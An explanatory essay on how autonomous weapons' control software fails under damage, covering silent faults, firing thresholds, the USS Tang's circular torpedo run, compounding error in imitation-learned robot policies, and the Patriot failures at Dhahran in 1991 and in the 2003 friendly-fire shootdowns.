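# Malfunction and damage in autonomous weapons: how control software fails and what ethical controllers can do about it

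## Autonomous weapons, their control software and the ways they can fail

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In a volume from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017), the roboticist Ronald Arkin lists ships' close-in guns, surface-to-air missiles, cruise missiles and mines among systems that already use lethal force without direct supervision, and he cites a count of at least 30 nations that have or are developing such systems. Because no person has to approve each attack, a broken sensor or a wrong line of code can cause an attack that nobody intended. Some researchers, including Arkin, have proposed adding software that checks each attack against the law of war before the weapon fires. Whether such a check still works on a damaged weapon depends on what has broken and whether the software can detect it.

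The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American autonomous weapons, has nearly the same definition. It counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator monitors it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

The international definition of an autonomous weapon is still in dispute. The GGE on LAWS, an expert group working under a UN treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, began from a text about systems that can "select and engage a target", which is reproduced in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. By December 2025 the group's *Rolling text* (2025) had "identify, select, and engage", so a weapon must also be able to identify a target to count. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript,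 the group's chair later told delegates that the test is what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed for. In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the resulting definition workable and asked states not to weaken it. No treaty yet uses this definition. In November 2026 states gave themselves two years to draft an instrument and left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

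### From sensor to shot

An imaginary armed robot guards the road into a supply depot. It has a camera fixed to its hull, a machine gun on a powered turret, and a computer. A figure comes up the road.

The camera produces an image, which is a grid of brightness values. Recognition software turns the grid into a label with a score, such as "person with rifle, 0.9", and a position in the image. Further code converts that position into a bearing and a range. The decision step then applies the robot's rules, checking whether the figure is inside the guarded zone, whether the score is high enough and whether the operator has authorised fire at this hour. If every condition holds, motors swing the turret to the computed bearing, sensors in the turret signal that it has arrived, and the gun fires. The software then uses a new camera image to estimate whether the target is down.

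Real weapons follow much the same sequence. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Navy, describe the Phalanx, a 20mm ship-mounted gun that shoots at incoming missiles. Its radars and computer automatically search for, detect and track targets, evaluate the threat, fire and assess the kill. The SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun for the border with the North, uses a shorter sequence. Its cameras can pick out a person even by starlight, but it does not have to distinguish friend from foe because the army presumes that anyone who enters the zone is an enemy. If that presumption is wrong, the gun will treat someone who is not an enemy as one, however good its cameras are.

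None of these steps yields certainty. Lin and colleagues point out that a robot's decision to use lethal force will rest on probabilities. A robot with several sensors must also assign each one a degree of credibility before combining their readings. If a camera cracks, the figure set when it was intact will be too high, and the software will keep using it until something prompts a change.

### Three layers of control

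In 2008, Lin and colleagues described the software that runs this sequence as usually having three layers. The lowest, the reactive layer, links a sensor reading to a movement almost instantly, like a reflex. On the depot robot, it would stop the wheels when an obstacle appears just ahead. The highest, the deliberative layer, handles the slower work of planning, learning, navigating, finding the robot's position and communicating with people. Between them, a supervisory layer oversees the reactive layer and translates commands from the deliberative layer into instructions the reactive layer can execute, such as turning "Cover the north gate" into a series of headings and turret angles.

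One damaged part can therefore cause errors on different timescales. The reactive layer might register a crack across the lens as an obstacle and halt the robot at once. The deliberative layer might record the same crack on its map as a wall, and the robot would plan its patrols around this nonexistent wall for the rest of the day.

### Faults, failures and what lies between

Suppose a stone cracks the camera lens of a robot that guards a road. The crack is a *fault*, which is a defect in a part. A jammed rudder or a wrong line of code is also a fault. A *failure* is behaviour of the whole system that departs from what its makers and operators intended, such as letting a raider through or shooting a road worker. A fault does not always cause a failure. If the crack runs through a corner of the image that only ever shows sky, the robot guards the road as well as before.

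The Department of Defense defines failure more broadly, as any "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality." Its list of causes is useful because many of them can make a weapon fail even when every component works. These include operator mistakes, enemy jamming and decoys, and battlefield situations that no designer anticipated.

*Degraded operation* is continued operation with some functions lost or less accurate. Suppose the stone destroys the camera. The image goes black, the software registers the missing signal, and the robot carries on with a heat sensor. It can still patrol and shoot, but the heat sensor shows people without showing whether they are holding a rifle or a shovel. Because the software has registered the loss, a programmer could at least have written a rule for this case, such as holding fire until an operator has looked.

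A *silent fault*, one that the system does not detect, provides no such opening. The system treats wrong data or a wrong movement as correct. For example, the stone might leave the lens whole but twist the camera two degrees in its mount. The picture would stay sharp, and the camera would pass every routine check.

The arithmetic of robot vision shows why the error goes unnoticed. Lozano-Pérez (1983), in *Robot Programming*, a survey of industrial robots, works through the case of an arm that must find a bracket on a table:

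Bracket = Cam · Bkt

Each term is a transform, a four-by-four matrix that combines a rotation with a shift. *Bkt* is the bracket's position relative to the camera, as measured by the vision system. *Cam* is the camera's position in the room, which the program treats as known. Their product is the bracket's position in the room, and the arm moves there. In an armed robot, a human target replaces the bracket and the robot's hull replaces the room. After the stone hits, *Bkt* is still right but *Cam* is off by two degrees, so the product is too, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error. At 100 metres the error is about 3.5 metres, enough to aim the gun at someone standing next to the target.

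The robot needs an independent measurement to detect a twisted camera. In another of Lozano-Pérez's examples, two arms assemble a pump. When one of them has gripped a cover from the conveyor belt, the program compares the measured opening of the fingers with the expected one. A mismatch raises an error, which he notes may mean that the vision or control system is malfunctioning. Such tests take up most of the code in many robot programs. A failed test does little harm with an arm, which can open its fingers and try again. The only comparable test for a gun is the shot itself, and the kill assessment comes after that. To catch a twisted camera before the gun fires, the checks have to compare the camera with something else on board.

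### Not firing, and firing wrongly

The damaged camera can cause two opposite kinds of failure. In a failure of omission, the weapon does not fire at a target it was meant to stop. In a failure of commission, it fires when it should not, or hits something other than the target. The depot robot may correctly identify the raider and apply its rules, but still shoot the wrong person because the bearing is off. The Department of Defense calls this an unintended engagement, which means force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term also covers civilian harm beyond what the law and the commander's intent allow.

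Most machines should stop when a fault is suspected, as a factory arm can with only some loss of production. But if a Phalanx stops, the ship's crew may die, because it operates in full-automatic mode only as the last defence against missiles that have got past everything else. The Pentagon's directive requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area to break off or ask an operator, but it also specifies that minimizing failure does not mean driving risk to its lowest level "by never engaging targets". The military's reasons for wanting autonomy also weigh against stopping. One of them, as Arkin explains in the UNODA volume, is that robots should keep functioning, as a soldier would, when communications are down.

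Arkin also argues that a robot should wait when it is unsure of a target, even if it is destroyed as a result, because it need not protect itself. This argument is good for a robot alone on a road but much weaker if thirty people are asleep in the depot behind it.

A rough calculation makes the difference plain. Let *p* be the probability that an object really is an attacker, *C* the harm of firing if it is not, and *M* the harm of holding fire if it is. Firing risks an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*C*, and holding fire risks *pM*. Firing is the smaller risk only when

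*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*)

If a missed attacker would do nine times the harm of a mistaken shot, as might be true of a missile closing on a ship in open sea, the threshold is 0.1. For a robot in a street full of civilians, the ratio might be reversed, making the threshold 0.9. These numbers are invented, and the law of war does not let a commander decide by this ratio alone, but the formula shows that no single default, whether "when in doubt, stop" or its opposite, suits every weapon. An undetected fault can defeat even a cautious threshold. If a cracked lens produces images that justify a confidence of no more than 0.5, but the recognition software outputs 0.95, the robot will clear a threshold of 0.9 and fire.

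Stopping is not always physically possible either. A missile in flight cannot pause, and a robot that stops in the road still has its weapons.

### Three ways of instructing a robot

How a fault becomes a failure depends partly on how people instructed the robot. Lozano-Pérez sorted the robot programming systems of his day into three categories on that basis.

In guided programming, also called guiding, a person moves the robot's arm to each position the job requires, by hand or with a hand-held control box. The system records the joint coordinates at each position, along with signals such as "close gripper", and the robot then replays the record. The basic form has no loops, conditions or computation, but it is enough for spot welding and spray painting, where the next workpiece is always in the same place.

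Robot-level programming means writing in a language with commands for reading sensors, choosing between actions and moving. One program in the survey, written in a 1970s language called WAVE, picks up a pin. If the fingers close too far, they have missed the pin, so the arm opens its hand, moves down an inch and tries again. When the permitted attempts run out, the program reports the missing pin and waits for the operator. The programmer had to anticipate each of these cases.

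With task-level programming, the user states only the result, such as "insert peg in hole", and a planner works out the grasp, the path and the sensor checks. The planner needs a world model, a stored description of the surroundings that includes how uncertain each position is. It also needs a description of the robot itself, which later sections call a self-model, covering its joint limits, acceleration and sensor capabilities. In 1983, task-level systems existed only in laboratories.

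The survey's categories were applied to factory arms, so applying them to weapons is an analogy. Factory owners arranged the workplace to remove surprises, with feeders that delivered each part to a known spot, and nobody was trying to deceive the machine. The categories overlapped even in the factory, since every system in the survey used some guiding and a task-level planner's output is itself a robot-level program. A weapon is likely to mix them more. For example, a soldier might drive the depot robot round its patrol route once to record the route, while programmers write its firing rules and a planner steers it around a parked lorry. The categories therefore describe parts of a weapon's software better than they describe whole weapons.

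Learned behaviour fits these categories least well. Lin and colleagues argue that military robots will have to learn, because no programmer can foresee every situation in a war. A recogniser trained on many thousands of labelled pictures resembles guiding in that people supplied examples instead of instructions. But instead of replaying those examples, it labels images unlike any in its training, including images taken through a cracked lens. In practice it tends to sit inside a robot-level program, where Lozano-Pérez put the vision module. It is a separate system that passes the program a finished symbol, such as "pump cover, here", without the raw data. If the symbol is wrong, the outcome can be a failure even when the rules that act on it are flawless, and an engineer looking for the cause may not find a wrong line of code.

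### Two rules of the law of war

Two legal rules provide much of the standard for judging what a damaged weapon does. *Distinction* requires attackers to target only military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage.

Both rules depend on facts that a weapon has to get from its sensors. Distinction requires the depot robot to tell the rifle from the shovel. For proportionality, it must also estimate who else is nearby, and it will not count a bystander hidden by the crack in its lens. Lin and colleagues imagine a robot that refuses an order to release a missile because it calculates that the civilians in a house far outnumber the insurgents. If a sensor were faulty, the same robot could count too few civilians and release the missile under the same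 rule.

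## Guided programming and weapons that follow a recorded course

A guided robot arm only replays recorded joint angles and signals. Most industrial robots in 1983 worked this way, by position control alone, and Lozano-Pérez notes that they had no significant sensing of anything outside the arm. A welding robot of this kind therefore switches on its welding gun at the same point in the sequence whether or not a car body is in front of it.

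The arm has sensors in its joints, so the controller can detect a wrong angle if a joint jams. But a recorded sequence contains no conditional instructions, so any response has to come from elsewhere, such as a cut-out that stops the motors. The joint sensors can't detect some other kinds of damage. If a forklift bends the forearm, every joint still reaches its recorded angle, but the gun welds the wrong spot. Some guiding systems of the period could also find the edge of a misplaced pallet by moving the arm until a switch tripped, but this goes beyond plain replay.

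The same thing can happen to a recorded route. Suppose a soldier drives the depot robot round its patrol and the robot stores the route as wheel rotations: enough for 200 metres forward, a left turn, then enough for 150 metres forward. A year later, wear has reduced the tyres' circumference by 2%, so the robot turns left 4 metres early, perhaps into a ditch. This is a silent fault because all the wheel counts match the record. The robot would also fail to detect a lorry parked across the route since the recording.

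### Circular torpedo runs and the loss of USS Tang

The closest weapon to a guided robot is probably the gyroscope-steered torpedo of the Second World War. The crew set an angle before firing, and after leaving the tube the torpedo turned to that heading and then ran straight, according to Amusing Planet (2019), a popular history site. Unlike the robot, the torpedo was not led through its course beforehand, but in both cases people fix the whole course in advance and nothing outside the machine can change it.

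The torpedo did sense its own heading, using a gyroscope, a spinning wheel whose axis keeps pointing the same way while the hull turns around it. The angle between the axis and the hull shows how far the torpedo has strayed from its course. According to the US Navy's 1957 textbook *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, compressed air spun the gyroscope in the electric Mark 18 and worked the engine that moved the rudder. If a wave knocked the nose to the right, the rudder steered the torpedo back on course.

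A circular run begins when this loop breaks. The rudder may jam hard over, and the correction then has no effect even though the gyroscope still gives the right heading. Or the gyroscope itself may fail, and the steering engine then holds the rudder over to remove an error that does not exist. Either way the motor keeps running and the torpedo keeps turning, back towards the ship that fired it. Meanwhile the warhead arms. On the Mark 18, a small propeller turned by the passing water armed it after about 200 yards, or 12 seconds at the rated speed of 29 knots. This delay protected the submarine from an explosion just outside the tube, but the propeller measured distance travelled through the water, which on a curved path can be much more than the distance from the submarine.

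This sequence sank the American submarine Tang on 24 October 1944, in the strait between Formosa (now Taiwan) and China. According to the Navy's war damage report, *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, the submarine withdrew to 10,000 yards before its final attack, and the crew spent about an hour on the last two torpedoes. They pulled them partly out of their tubes, inspected the gyroscopes and confirmed that the steering mechanism moved freely. Tang then returned to within about 900 yards of a crippled transport and fired both, with the gyroscopes set to zero so that the torpedoes would run straight. The first did, but the second curved sharply left as soon as it was out of the tube, broke the surface and kept turning.

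The crew could see the torpedo's glowing wake and knew almost at once that something was wrong, but they could not stop it. Tang went to emergency speed and tried to swing clear, which only moved the point of impact further aft. The torpedo, carrying 570 pounds of explosive, hit the port side near the stern about 20 seconds after firing. Nine men survived, as the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tang I (SS-306)* confirms. *USS Tang SS 306 Lost Boat*, a page from the submarine veterans' organisation USSVI, puts the dead at 78 and dates the loss to 25 October.

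At 29 knots a torpedo covers about 16 yards a second, or some 325 yards in 20 seconds. A circle with that circumference is only about 104 yards across, the length of the submarine. The torpedo probably never got much more than 100 yards from where it started, so a mechanism that armed the warhead only at a straight-line distance of 200 yards would have left it unarmed. These figures are approximate because Tang was moving and the torpedo may have slowed when it broke the surface. Tang's captain also recorded the 20 seconds from memory, about a year later, after his release from a Japanese prison camp.

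The Navy report gives no cause for the steering failure, and the explosion destroyed the evidence. The torpedo had passed an inspection of its steering parts, but a rudder that moves during a check in the tube can still stop moving once the torpedo is under way.

The submarine Tullibee probably sank in the same way in March 1944, according to evidence cited in the same report. Amusing Planet counts at least thirty circular runs by torpedoes from American submarines during the war, but it dates the loss of Tullibee four months later than the Navy does, so its count may also be unreliable.

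When the Navy wrote its report, its Bureau of Ordnance was still developing a device to prevent circular runs. Some of the new homing torpedoes of 1940 to 1946 had one, according to the Naval Submarine League's *Part Four*, a history of their development. Others ran straight to the target area before their homing systems switched on. The simplest device would stop the motor or disarm the warhead once the torpedo had turned more than, say, 180 degrees from its launch heading. It would have to measure the turn independently of the torpedo's gyroscope, because a failed gyroscope could register a straight run all the way round the circle. A 1907 treaty already prohibited torpedoes that remained dangerous after missing, but that rule did not protect a submarine from being hit by its own torpedo.

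### Learning from demonstrations

Imitation learning is a modern form of guiding. People still demonstrate the job, but the system uses the recordings to train a *policy*, a function that chooses an action from the current sensor readings, instead of replaying the movements. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, a neural network learns to predict what the demonstrator did in each recorded situation. If a soldier drove the depot robot round its route fifty times with the camera running, the network could learn to steer by the edge of the road, and worn tyres would matter much less.

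The weakness appears when the policy makes a small mistake. If the robot drifts half a metre to the left of anywhere the soldier drove, the camera shows more ditch and less road than any image in the training data. The demonstrations don't determine what the network will output for such an image. It may steer further left, which makes the next image even less like the training data.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task lasts *T* steps and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Let *ε* be the average chance per step that the learned policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator, measured in the situations that the demonstrator gets into. If *J* is the expected total cost of a run, then

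*J*(learned) ≤ *J*(demonstrator) + *T*²*ε*

A numerical example shows where the square comes from. With *T* = 100 and *ε* = 0.001, the chances of a mistake add up to 0.1 over the whole run. If each mistake spoiled one step and the policy then carried on as the demonstrator would, the expected extra cost would be 0.1. But suppose the policy never recovers from a mistake. In the worst case, all of the risk falls on the first step, so one run in ten goes wrong immediately and stays wrong for all 100 steps. The expected extra cost is then 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is *T*²*ε*. If the risk is spread evenly over the run, the expected extra cost is about 5, still fifty times the cost without compounding.

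The bound is an upper limit, and a policy that tends to drift back towards familiar situations will do much better. It also assumes that the demonstrator is deterministic, always taking the same action in the same situation. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the setting of Ross and Bagnell's analysis this way. The error rate has to hold on new runs as well as on the training data. For a weapon, the most important assumption is that the robot and its surroundings work as they did during the demonstrations. A cracked lens violates this assumption at the first step, before the policy has made any mistake, so a low *ε* measured on an undamaged robot guarantees nothing about how the damaged one will perform.

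The standard remedy is to collect demonstrations of recovery. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger, which does this in rounds. In each round, the learned policy runs, the expert labels the situations it reached with the correct action, and the system retrains on the old and new examples together. The training data then include the robot's own mistakes. If the expert can recover from any single mistake with limited loss, the policy's extra loss grows roughly in proportion to *T* instead of *T*².

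This works well where mistakes do little harm, as in the racing game and Super Mario used in Ross and Bagnell's earlier experiments. An armed robot could practise steering out of a ditch in a similar way, but an expert can only correct situations that the robot has reached. To learn to drive with a bent axle, the robot would have to practise with one, or with a good simulation of one, so somebody would have to think of that fault beforehand.

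### Tests with moved cameras and locked joints

Recent experiments measure how much this matters. Most use LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a plate in a drawer. The policies controlling the arm are vision-language-action models, large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They learn these tasks mostly from demonstrations.

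Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, disturbed the tasks in seven ways and tested ten models. Moving the camera or starting the arm in a different pose did the most harm, and several models that had succeeded more than 90% of the time fell below 20%. Newer systems do better, though unevenly. *RoboSeed* (2026) and *ΔWAM* (2026) both report results on the same disturbances:

| Model | Undisturbed | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | Source |
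|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | Fei and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | Fei and colleagues |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8% | 65.7% | 60.8% | *RoboSeed* |
| ΔWAM | 98.2% | 60.9% | 96.2% | *ΔWAM* |

An unfamiliar starting pose is close to what Ross and Bagnell had in mind, because it puts the arm where no demonstration began. The last row suggests that better training can nearly remove this problem. Camera changes remain harder to handle. The best competitor in the ΔWAM comparison reached about 76% with a moved camera, while the model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) dropped by 78.8 points to 9.8%. The depot robot's twisted camera is a fault of this kind, though it is twisted by only two degrees and the benchmark averages over many different changes of view.

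A second camera helps OpenVLA-OFT, which normally uses one on the arm's wrist and one watching from outside. When Fei and colleagues tested a version with only the outside camera, moving that camera cut its success rate from 95.3% to 16.8%. Blur and other image noise, the closest these tests come to a dirty lens, lowered the standard version's success rate by about 20 percentage points.

Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied damage to the arm itself in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*. They locked each of the arm's seven joints in turn. Average success fell from 96.6% to 48.4% for a model called π0.5, and from 95.8% to 42.3% for OpenVLA-OFT. The effect depended heavily on the joint. π0.5 still succeeded 86.9% of the time with one joint locked, but never with another. Some of these failures are weak evidence about the policy, because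 an arm with a locked shoulder may be physically unable to reach the plate. Jo and colleagues therefore also raised the friction in the joints, which leaves every position within reach. At the highest setting π0.5 succeeded 55.1% of the time, so much of the loss must come from how the policy handles a body that responds differently.

In the experiment that comes closest to testing compounding directly, they ran a policy with a locked joint for a while, then released the joint and let the policy continue with the arm working normally. The longer the lock had lasted, the less often the policy finished the task, because by the time the joint was released, the arm had reached positions from which the policy could not recover.

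The policy has no built-in way to detect any of this. In tests reported in *CAPABLE* (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues, 2026), a frozen policy kept issuing commands suited to an undamaged arm while one joint stayed locked, and its success rate fell from 91.4% to 24.8%. Adding a network that learned to correct the commands raised the rate to 59.3%.

Nearly all of these results come from simulation, and none involves a weapon. On a real arm, Jo and colleagues' uncorrected policy failed every trial with a joint locked, but they tried only two joints and one task. The success rates also don't distinguish an arm that freezes from one that picks up the wrong object, a difference that matters a great deal for a weapon. Fei and colleagues examined the second kind of failure by changing the instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, with both in view,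 and making similar swaps in other tasks. Success dropped almost to zero, even though the cameras and joints worked and the new instruction was clear. The arm tended to repeat the movement it had learned and go for the original object.

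## Robot-level programming and weapons that follow written rules

A robot-level program contains the conditional instructions that a recorded movement lacks. Suppose the soldiers at the depot carry small radios that answer a coded signal, so that the robot can tell them from raiders. Part of its firing program might look like this:

```
every 0.1 seconds:
    range = distance from rangefinder, in metres
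    score = camera's score for "person with rifle"
    reply = answer to coded signal
    if range < 100 and score > 0.9 and reply = none:
        turn turret to target
        fire
    otherwise:
        hold fire
```

An engineer can read this program and trace a bad shot to a particular line, but a missing line is harder to notice. Tests can miss it too, because somebody has to think of a case before testing it.

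Programs like this fail in four main ways. One is that the program may accept a wrong reading. If the rangefinder's cable breaks, the device might return 0, which passes a check for readings below 100. The programmer can add a line that rejects 0, but a reading stuck at 60 would still pass.

The robot may also meet a case that nobody wrote a rule for. A raider who raises his hands to surrender with a rifle slung across his chest still meets every condition for firing. A program doesn't usually stop when a case is missing. It takes whichever branch the robot's readings satisfy, so here the robot fires.

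The wrong object can also meet a threshold. A surveyor carrying a tripod might score 0.93. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would spare him, but it would also let through raiders whose rifles are half hidden.

The arithmetic or timing can also be wrong. If the turret takes half a second to turn, a man running at 5 metres per second moves 2.5 metres before the gun fires. Mechanical failure is a separate problem, and is a suspected cause of the 2007 accident at Lohatla, where an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers.

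### Patriot's two firing modes

The American Patriot air defence system has failed in all four ways. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its software classifies each track by flight path and other characteristics, and the system launches missiles at aircraft or other missiles. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of work on air defence systems, much of it as an Army psychologist. He explains that Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but fires unless an operator stops it in automatic mode. The automatic mode makes it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

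The contractor adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistaken classifications are more likely. Hawley's early studies found the automatic mode's rules too "brittle" for these conditions, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode. That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to work through each step of an engagement.

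### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud, a short-range ballistic missile, hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. It wounded another 97, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, and no Patriot battery fired at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, traced the failure to how the Patriot's computer handled time.

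Patriot's radar first searches a wide area. When it detects something that resembles a Scud, the software calculates a small region, called the range gate, where the object should appear next:

next position = last position + velocity × elapsed time

It then ignores everything outside the gate. If the radar finds an object inside, the software confirms it as a Scud and continues the engagement.

The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the software had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as 1/3 has no exact decimal form. In binary it begins 0.000110011001100 and the pattern never ends. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the software cut the number short. Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which makes each tick too short by

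0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.000000095 seconds

In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times, and the error grows to about 0.34 seconds. GAO calculated how far this would move the range gate:

| Hours of continuous operation | Time error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

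These shifts imply a Scud moving at about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the last figure would be about 575 metres, but either shift is far too large for Patriot to track the Scud. Israeli data had shown the gate shifting by 20% after 8 hours, and Patriot loses a Scud once the shift reaches 50%, at about 20 hours. This implies that the gate was roughly 275 metres across. The battery guarding Dhahran's air base had been running for over 100 hours, so its gate was about two and a half gate widths away from the Scud, and the software filtered out the missile as clutter.

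Skeel noticed that this explanation was incomplete. The range gate depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are slightly too small, the errors should almost cancel. For two pulses a second apart after 100 hours, the same short value of 0.1 would give times of 359,999.6567 and 360,000.6567 seconds, and the difference would still be 1 second to within a millionth. The trouble arose because programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to cope with fast ballistic missiles, but had not inserted it in all of the half a dozen or so places where the program needed it. The software then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which in this example gives 360,001 − 359,999.6567, or 1.3433 seconds.

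This fault was silent because the software finds the gate empty both when there is no Scud and when the gate is in the wrong place. The Army's Patriot Project Office, which was responsible for the software, did know about the fault. It received the Israeli data on 11 February, released a correction on 16 February, and warned users on 21 February that "very long run times" could shift the gate. The warning gave no number of hours, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Patriot's designers had expected the system to stay in one place for only a few hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack. Until then, soldiers could have reset the clock by switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

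The error explains why the battery did not fire, but the 28 people might have died even without it. Patriot might have missed with its gate in the right place, and Skeel mentions serious doubts about its ability to hit Scuds at all. Software that checks each proposed attack against the law of war could not have helped at Dhahran, because the failure was one of omission and there was no proposed attack to check.

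### The British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado at about 18,000 feet as the aircraft descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Both crew members were killed. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions and would have directly threatened the Patriot battery.

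The software checked for a certain flight profile and no reply to an identification signal. Its programmers had based the profile on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so the criteria were very broad, and a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The identification signal works much like the depot soldiers' radios. A transponder on the aircraft answers coded queries from an identification friend or foe (IFF) system. The Tornado did not answer the encrypted query, called Mode 4. Its transponder had passed a check on the ground, but the board found no firm evidence that it replied to any query during the mission, and considered a power failure the most likely reason. Some power failures did not set off the cockpit warning, so the crew probably did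 not know. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the missile battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. A power failure might also have stopped the Tornado from replying in Mode 1.

The broken part was in the target aircraft. Patriot's query equipment worked throughout, and the software correctly registered that no reply had come. The mistake was to treat the lack of a reply as a sign of an enemy, since a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder would not reply either. Procedures existed for aircraft that had lost their IFF, but a crew could follow them only if it knew about the loss.

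The soldiers in the battery had about one minute to decide. Their screen showed an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. They could not easily check it, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they had to reach headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board described the battery as operating autonomously, but it was referring to this isolation, not to the firing mode. It concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the missile had been real, waiting might have got them killed.

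It is less clear how much of the decision was the crew's. The Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile, but Hawley attributes both fatal Patriot shootdowns of 2003 to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The mode may not have made much difference, because the crew had a minute to decide and their training discouraged doubt.

The number of friendly aircraft made even a rare misclassification dangerous. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties, but it had so few missiles to shoot at that these were two of its eleven engagements. The rules worked well against the missiles themselves. The board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the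 ninth probably so. A US military spokesperson told Arms Control Today that batteries also held fire against six other missiles because of where they were predicted to land (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*).

### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. The precaution failed on 2 April, when Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew his F/A-18 Hornet back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The NBC News story *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* describes the incident.

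In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference caused Patriot to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched to its own seeker, which searched for a ballistic missile and found the Hornet.

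Other accounts give people a larger role. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the Hornet for an Iraqi missile, according to the military investigation reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a later study by the Center for Naval Analyses, which found that the operator approved Patriot's recommendation to fire without checking it independently. The disagreement affects the remedy, because better training might lead an operator to refuse a bad recommendation but is less likely to help an officer who does not realise that his order will launch a missile.

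Two batteries reporting the same missile would normally count as confirmation, but their reports were not independent evidence if their radars produced the false track between them. An identification signal might not have helped either. Hawley does not say whether the Hornet's transponder replied to a query, but even a reply might not have removed a false track elsewhere in the sky.

An operator could still have aborted the missile in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight. He recalls that the general who asked for a study of the shootdowns described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

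Between the two fatal shootdowns, the pilot of an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to his aircraft, but nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board reports that the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one, so automatic weapons were not the only source of misidentification.

### Normal accidents or bad software development

Hawley calls the 2003 shootdowns "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 book of that name. Perrow's theory concerns systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators can't foresee. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly that nobody has time to contain a small mistake. Tight coupling needs central control, while complexity needs people on the spot who understand the system and can act freely. Perrow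 argued that accidents in such systems are inevitable because an organisation can't fully provide both.

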